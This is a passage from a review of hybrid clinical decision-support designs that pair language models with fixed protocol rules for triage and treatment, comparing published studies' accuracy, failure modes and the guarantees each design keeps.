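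The second version, TRACE, went live in June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates each message into English and identifies any symptoms that appear on a clinician-written list of 184, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules, initially 231, then classify the message as an emergency or not. For example, a baby moving less counts as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first.

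The new version caught 81% of the 147 emergencies among 427 test messages, and the old one caught 57%. Most of that gain came from writing the rules down. The model caught 84% when it was given the same rules and made the decisions itself, and the difference from 81% could be due to chance. Separating the reading of messages from the application of rules mainly made the source of mistakes easier to find. TRACE missed a pregnant woman's blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only pregnancies already classed as high-risk, which clinicians can correct by widening the rule. It also raised a false alarm about a woman who had asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, because the model recorded that she herself had trouble breathing. The rule was sound, so engineers have to improve how the model reads messages.

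By the time of the paper, TRACE had handled 152,421 messages, and clinicians had added 48 rules without engineers' help. Nurses marked 17.8% of its alarms as false, whereas 38% of alarms in the test were false. The drop is suspicious because emergencies were probably rarer among the live messages than in the test, which should have made a larger share of alarms false. Either the test messages were unusually hard or nurses leave many false alarms unmarked. If nurses also fail to report missed emergencies, the finding that missed emergencies did not increase is weak evidence.

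*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for nurses who advise callers by phone. GPT-5.2 chooses one of 314 guidelines and answers each of its yes-or-no questions from the nurse's note. The software then checks the answers in order, starting with the most urgent question, and the first "yes" sets the level of care. The system chose the right level in 95% of 566 invented cases, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines.

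The guidelines' publisher wrote each of those cases to test a particular question, so the notes contained the details needed to apply the guideline. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinicians thought those descriptions had too little detail to reach a decision without asking the caller for more information.

ALLMTS treats any finding the note does not mention as absent. This would be dangerous in a clinic, because health workers often leave danger signs unchecked, and if a note omitted convulsions, the rules would process the case as if the child had none. ePOCT+ at least requires the health worker to enter an answer. A hybrid for clinics needs a separate value for "not recorded" and should ask the health worker for the missing finding before the rules run. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that does this.

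### MedDEx

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested the same division of labour on a much larger set of guidelines. Their framework, MedDEx, published in October 2026, turns a patient's record into an answer or treatment plan in four steps:

1. The model receives the record and a list of the conditions on which the guideline depends. It returns a value for each condition, chosen from a fixed set, and extracts raw facts such as the size of a tumour.
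2. Fixed rules calculate whatever follows from the raw facts, such as the stage of a cancer. The values and the calculated results together form the patient's "state".
3. The software starts at the guideline's first question and follows the branch that matches the state until it reaches an end point, which lists one or more permitted decisions.
4. The model receives the record, the state and the guideline text for the permitted decisions, and writes the answer.

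The model plays no part in the two middle steps, so the same state always leads to the same permitted decisions.

On the MEGA-CDP benchmark, the small open model Qwen3-8B agreed with the guidelines' conclusions 96.3% of the time, up from 83.2% when the model was simply asked. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that the guideline may leave several options open on these questions, so the model still has to choose between them.

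The third benchmark used real lung cancer records. MedDEx identified the exact stage in 30% of the Chinese versions and 32% of the English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the model alone. Even so, a treatment rule that depends on the stage would start from the wrong stage in more than two-thirds of cases.

Two further experiments on the English lung cancer records tested the rules and their inputs separately. In the first, the fixed rules and language models applying the written rules themselves received the same patient state and reference stage. The fixed rules chose the same treatment category as the clinician's plan in 80% of cases. The best model result was 60%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. The second experiment showed that the rules depended on reliable inputs. Agreement fell from 67% with the full system to 25% when the same rules received a free-text summary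 and the model's own guess at the stage.

These results probably exaggerate the advantage of fixed rules over today's leading models. Lu and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are far less capable than the leading ones. In the phone triage study, GPT-5.2 reached 90% when it read the chosen guideline and picked the outcome itself, only five percentage points below the full system. Much of MedDEx's testing also concerned cancer, which is very different from a nurse deciding whether a cough needs amoxicillin.

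### The model works through the guideline

A designer can also hand over more of the guideline to the model. The loosest way is to paste the text into the instructions and let the model choose an outcome. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version, in which software puts the guideline's questions to the model one at a time, such as whether the patient has a sudden, extremely severe headache, and each answer determines the next question. Ordinary code follows the branches and logs every answer, so a reader can see where a case went wrong. But the model still makes every judgement, and one mistaken "yes" near the top can end the process before it reaches the right question.

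Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o on 323 invented patients with headaches, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. The system missed none of the patients who needed referral, but software that referred everybody would also have missed none, and all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients did need referral. Only the headache set had many patients who did not need referral. There were 30 of them, and the reported precision implies that the system wrongly referred about 21.

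GPT-4o did worse at choosing the right referral or treatment. It scored 0.44 for headaches, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. It had few problems with numerical test results, but it often mishandled statements that a symptom was absent, such as "denies neurological deficits", and struggled to tell new pain from pain that had failed to improve for several weeks. Notes about sick children contain many statements of both kinds. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones very likely make fewer of these mistakes.

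### The model advises and rules block listed errors

A third approach keeps the language model's wide scope by leaving its advice open-ended, and adds fixed checks around that advice. Health workers in Kenya have used one such tool, AIFYA, with real patients. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes its introduction on tablets in the newborn units of three public hospitals between September 2024 and June 2025. A model from the GPT-4 family, with extra training, writes recommendations, each linked to the relevant page of the national protocols. Software with fixed rules checks that doses are within a permitted range and warns about danger signs and drugs the baby should not have. The health worker must accept, change or reject every recommendation before continuing.

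Specialists in newborn care reviewed 118 recommendations. They rated 88 as correct, 18 as partly correct and 12 (10%) as incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. Four answers to the 40 difficult questions about doses and fluids were incorrect, although the range checks should help with these questions. Most of the problems concerned adjusting doses for extremely premature babies. A range check can catch a dose ten times too high, but not one that is within the permitted range and wrong for a particular baby.

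The citations to the protocols did not solve the problem either. Only five of the 118 citations were wrong, so at least seven of the 12 incorrect recommendations came with a citation that the specialists accepted. A busy nurse who saw the right page number would have had little reason to doubt the advice. The study did not measure whether health workers accepted the incorrect recommendations. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the babies did better.

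Designers can place the checks before or after the model. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a Ugandan tool that runs a small model on a laptop without an internet connection. Its software screens the health worker's question before the model receives it and refuses five kinds of request, including those for children's doses. They argue that a refusal written in code gives the same result every time and still works if the model is replaced, whereas instructing the model to refuse might not work. In *Medi-Gemma* (2026), fixed safety rules instead check the model's answer before the clinician sees it.

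Walusimbi and colleagues are right that code is the better place for a safety rule, but their test of it was small. The screen correctly refused nine questions and passed the other 12. Nine is too few to rule out that it could let through more than a quarter of such requests in practice. The screen also relies on particular words, so an unusual phrasing might get past it. It checks the question rather than the answer, so it would not stop a dose that the model gave without being asked.

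Checks can block only the errors that someone has listed. Kenyan physicians who reviewed Penda's records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found that many of the harmful answers left out an important diagnosis. A rule can stop a dangerous drug from appearing on the screen, but to catch a missing diagnosis, it must specify when that diagnosis should appear, and writing enough such rules would amount to writing a protocol.

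### The model drafts rules that people check and freeze

The most cautious design uses the language model only before patient care begins. The model turns a written guideline into rules, clinicians correct them, and health workers then use the corrected rules as an ordinary protocol.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared every rule with the sentence it came from. They judged most rules correct and found very little invented content. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also repeatedly missed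 the order of events in an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct.

A missing word is easy to overlook in a rule that otherwise reads well, so reviewers need the original sentence beside each rule, as these clinicians had. Reviewers also work under much better conditions than a nurse with patients waiting, because they can spend an afternoon on one rule and then run automated tests on the finished set.

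When the researchers ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients, the software produced 77% of the recommendations it should have, and 89% of those it produced were right. Most of the errors occurred because the language model misread the patient descriptions, rather than because of the rules. A health worker who answered the questions directly would avoid that source of error.

Models do much worse when they have no guideline to translate. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, to write triage rules for COVID-19 patients. They compared the results with rules that senior clinicians had written and two hospitals had used. Average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. The clinicians' rules may not have been right in every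 disagreement, but the researchers reasonably conclude that the models' rules are only a first draft.

Drafting rules with a language model could save a lot of time, since adapting ePOCT+ to each new country took a team of experts. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write the rules for MedDEx, then checked and froze them before testing. They point out that their review was not the independent clinical validation that a health ministry would need.

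### A model only outside the protocol's scope

A clinic could also keep its protocol unchanged and use a language model only for patients the protocol excludes. A health worker would follow the fixed rules for a child with a cough and get open-ended advice, clearly labelled as such, for a 40-year-old with chest pain. None of the hybrids described here works this way, although this design is probably the simplest to build.

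The protocol's guarantees would hold in full for the children it covers, as long as a fixed rule, such as an age limit, decides which tool responds. Designers would also have to stop health workers from asking the model for a second opinion whenever the protocol advised against an antibiotic. But a child with a rare disease that looks like a cold would still get the protocol's answer, and the case would never reach the model. In a clinic network like Penda's, about two-thirds of patients would be too old for a children's protocol, so most of the advice would come without the protocol's guarantees.

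### The designs against the five guarantees

| Design | Same input, same advice | Only approved advice | Traceable to a rule | Stops outside its limits | Fixed until a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads, rules decide | For the same findings, not the same notes | Yes, if the screen shows approved text | Yes, back to the findings | Only if the model reads the relevant facts correctly | Rules yes, reading no |
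| Model works through the guideline | No | Yes, if it must choose a listed outcome | To a logged answer, not to its cause | Not reliably | Guideline yes, model no |
| Model advises, rules block | No | No | Only when a rule blocks something | Only for listed limits | Only the blocking rules |
| Model drafts, people approve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model only outside the scope | Inside the scope | Inside the scope | Inside the scope | No, the model answers instead | Inside the scope |

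When a hybrid design applies fixed rules to a model's reading of a case, the guarantees cover only the steps after that reading. Janiszewski and colleagues ran one such system, ALLMTS, ten times on the same 50 notes, and the urgency level changed at least once for three notes. The rules had not changed, so the model must have chosen a different guideline or answered a question differently.

When a supplier retires a model, its replacement is easier to test in such a design than in a system that gives open-ended advice. The clinic can run the new model on stored notes and have a computer compare its findings with a list that people have already confirmed. With open-ended advice, physicians would need to score the answers again.

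### When eight findings must all be right

The advice for the girl with a cough depends on about eight findings, including her age, temperature, danger signs, breathing rate and CRP result. Suppose a model reads each finding correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all eight correctly is 0.98 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.98^8 = 0.85

So in about 15% of children, the rules would start from at least one wrong finding. They would still run correctly, and the record would show a clear and traceable reason for the advice, even though the advice was meant for a child with slightly different findings.

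Published figures for reading accuracy vary a lot. In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026), a rule engine sent yes-or-no questions about free text to two models running on local computers, which answered 72% and 93% of them correctly. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy for a system that interprets patients' replies to a flowchart's questions. However, the replies were artificial, and the figure includes as acceptable those cases where the system identified its interpretation as uncertain. The table applies the same calculation to these figures.

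| Accuracy per finding | Source | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | Eapen and colleagues, weaker model | 7% |
| 93% | Eapen and colleagues, better model | 56% |
| 98% | Invented example | 85% |
| 99.1% | *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* | 93% |
| 99.9% | Invented example | 99% |

The assumption that errors are independent is not exactly right, because they tend to cluster in badly written notes, which leaves more of the other notes free of errors. But the lung cancer results are close to what independence would predict. A stage has three parts (the tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread), and MedDEx, using the model Qwen2.5-7B, got them right in 52%, 71% and 67% of the English cases respectively. If the errors were independent, all three parts would be right in 25% of cases, and they were right in 27%.

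A misread finding does not always change the advice. Reading 38 breaths a minute as 37 would rarely matter, but missing a convulsion could be fatal. If one error in three changed the advice, misreadings would lead to the wrong advice for about 5% of children, compared with 15% if every error did.

The model should be compared with data entry by real health workers, who also make errors. A 2% reading error looks small next to the many breathing rates that Tanzanian staff entered without counting, but the model reads what the health worker wrote, so its errors add to the human ones. If health workers record each finding correctly 95% of the time, all eight will be right for 66% of children when they enter the answers directly. If a model reads each finding from their notes with 98% accuracy, the share falls to 56%.

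Free-text notes may also contain fewer guesses than forms. A nurse who has not counted the breaths can leave them out of a note, while a required field pushes her to guess. A hybrid that detected the missing count and prompted her for it might collect better data than the protocol does, but she might also type a guess at that point. None of these studies tested which happens.

Designers can have the tablet list the findings the model has read, so that the health worker can confirm or correct them before the rules run. The guarantees would then apply to answers that a person had approved, as they do in an ordinary protocol. If health workers caught half of the reading errors, the share of children with all eight findings read correctly would rise from 85% to 92%, and if they caught nine in ten, it would reach 98%. Health workers have a poor record of catching bad advice, but catching reading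 errors is easier because they have just examined the child and need no medical knowledge to see that a number is wrong.

But when the list is usually right, health workers soon start tapping "yes" out of habit. Software can shorten the list by rerunning the rules with each finding changed and asking only about those that would alter the advice. For a girl with a CRP of 60, that would include her breathing rate and the CRP result, but probably not whether her temperature was 38.4°C or 38.6°C.

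### When the final wording departs from the rule

A language model that writes the text the health worker reads can introduce errors after the rules have finished. The rules may classify a child's illness as a cold that needs no antibiotic, and the model may add that amoxicillin is worth considering if the fever lasts. A nurse who is already inclined to prescribe would probably remember the suggestion about amoxicillin.

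MedDEx carries this risk because the model writes the final plan. When Qwen3-8B received the correct lung cancer stage, it scored about 70% on drug precision, the benchmark's measure of how well the listed drugs match the clinician's plan. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because the rules selected the wrong part of the guideline or the clinician departed from it. Still, limiting the model to the right section of a guideline does not ensure that it repeats the section accurately.

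TRACE largely avoids the problem because its rules produce only a label, emergency or not. A treatment tool could do something similar by displaying the approved text word for word, with doses from a fixed calculator. The model could add a friendlier explanation underneath, but nobody would have approved that explanation.

### Whether trial results carry over

In the ePOCT+ trials, antibiotic prescribing in completed visits fell by about two-thirds and children recovered about as often. These results may not carry over to a language model connected to the ePOCT+ rules, because the trials tested a tablet that asked the questions, which prompted health workers to check more signs. If health workers went back to writing notes in their own way, they might also go back to examining children as they did before, and the same rules would then be applied to less information.

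The ePOCT+ results did not carry over to the similar TIMCI protocol in Tanzania, which had no CRP blood test and less mentoring. Adding a language model would change a protocol at least as much as removing that test, so a hybrid may not keep the protocol's results either.

Evidence about language models does not apply to hybrids either. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested open-ended advice, so its finding of no clear effect on recovery is not evidence for or against a design in which rules make the decision. *Integrating AI-Driven Triage into Digital Pharmacy Systems for Rational Antibiotic Use* (Ghosh, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hybrid for pharmacies, but its reported results come from a digital system already running in 28 pharmacies, when the language model was still only a proposal. With that existing system, the share of people who took antibiotics without medical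 advice fell from 4.05% to 0.86%.

No published trial seems to have compared patients' recovery with and without a hybrid of this kind. Noora Health plans a randomised trial, but it will test the whole WhatsApp service rather than TRACE alone.

Researchers could first run a cheaper study in which health workers use ePOCT+ as usual and also write a short note. A model would read the note in the background without showing anybody the result. If the hybrid and the protocol gave the same advice in all 3,000 visits, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 1 in 1,000. That would settle whether the model misreads notes, at least those by people whom the tablet had just prompted to examine the child. To learn what happens without those prompts, researchers would have to remove them at some clinics and compare the children's outcomes with those at clinics that kept them.

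Existing evidence applies best to hybrid designs in which the language model does not change how the protocol works in the clinic. If a team used a model to convert the approved ePOCT+ rules into new software, and tests showed that the tablet behaved exactly as before, the earlier trials would still apply. They would also apply to children in a clinic that used a model only for adults, provided that the extra tool did not leave staff with less time for the children.
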